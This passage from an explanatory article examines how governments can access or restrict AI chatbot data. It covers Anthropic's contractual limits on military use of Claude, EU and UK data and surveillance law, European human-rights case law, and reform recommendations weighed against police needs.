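Contracts can formally limit how a government department uses an AI assistant, but Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company had no technological means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The government version kept risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an analyst had used Claude to sort Americans by their politics, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

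A company could enforce its terms by training the model to refuse. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear something close to this, so more enforceable terms are easier for a government to call a security risk. A government can also switch to a supplier with less restrictive terms, or download and run an open model.

Anthropic's refusal revealed to the public what the Pentagon wanted, and OpenAI then had to explain and tighten its own agreement. But a company that gives up its restrictions quietly would prompt no such debate. Leaving this decision to Amodei or Altman is also open to a fair democratic objection, since nobody elected them. If Americans don't want the military to use AI for mass surveillance at home, Congress can prohibit it for every supplier.

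### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and requires a special justification for holding data about health or political opinions. This leaves less data for governments to demand. But the regulation contains exceptions for legal obligations, a separate directive covers the police, and national security lies largely outside EU law.

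The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, speeds up cross-border access to data. A French judge can now order a provider's office in Ireland to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, instead of going through the Irish authorities. A judge must approve orders for content, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The US rules on stored data have no such threshold.

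The regulation may not cover chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to those for which storing users' data is a defining feature. ChatGPT stores conversations, but a lawyer could argue that storage isn't a defining feature because people use ChatGPT for the answers. An order must also identify a user or account unless its only purpose is to find out who the user is, so courts may have to decide whether a reverse prompt search falls under that exception.

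In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed bulk interception but required an independent body to authorise it at the outset, with supervision during the operation and review afterwards. Britain's older system failed partly because a minister approved the warrants. In 2023 the court held that people living outside Britain could also complain about British interception. Foreigners therefore have more protection under this case law than under any of the warrant proposals for Section 702. But the court depends on governments to carry out its judgments.

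Britain has expanded its agencies' powers. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 relaxed the safeguards for bulk datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. Chats that users published through shared links might qualify, though private logs almost certainly would not. The Act also lets ministers require certain companies to notify the government before changing a service in ways that would reduce the government's access to data. An AI company subject to this requirement might have to tell the Home Office before introducing sealed servers.

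### Recommendations and the police case

EFF wants AI companies to make three promises: to fight bulk orders in court, to notify users before complying with a demand, and to regularly publish counts of the demands they receive, with bulk orders listed separately. OpenAI already promises to notify users, with exceptions, and publishes counts that don't list bulk orders separately. The promise to fight bulk orders would be the most valuable, because people can't object to secret searches of their records. But a company can break a promise when a government threatens its contracts, and Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic shows how much a company can lose by refusing.

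In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis makes nineteen recommendations to providers, courts, regulators and legislators in Europe and the United States. He thinks existing law needs targeted changes, not replacement. He mainly argues for combining policy, including the everyday decisions of engineers and product managers, with systems that the provider can't read. He proposed such a system, called "Sealed Mode," before Meta launched Incognito Chat. The combination makes sense because a law can protect sealed servers from an order to open them, and the servers can protect users if the law changes.

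Police have a reasonable case against some of these limits. Investigators often use subpoenas to gather the evidence they need for a warrant, so requiring a warrant for every record could stop an inquiry before it started. A suspect who receives notice can delete files, warn accomplices or threaten a witness. A privilege could keep the only written evidence of a planned murder out of court.

These arguments are much weaker against requiring a warrant for content, because OpenAI already requires one and still meets most of the content requests it receives. Lawmakers could leave basic account details available by subpoena, allow judges to delay notice for a fixed period, and keep the exception for emergencies. The police would lose most from a total ban on reverse searches, because in cases like the Denver arson they have no suspect to name in any other kind of warrant.
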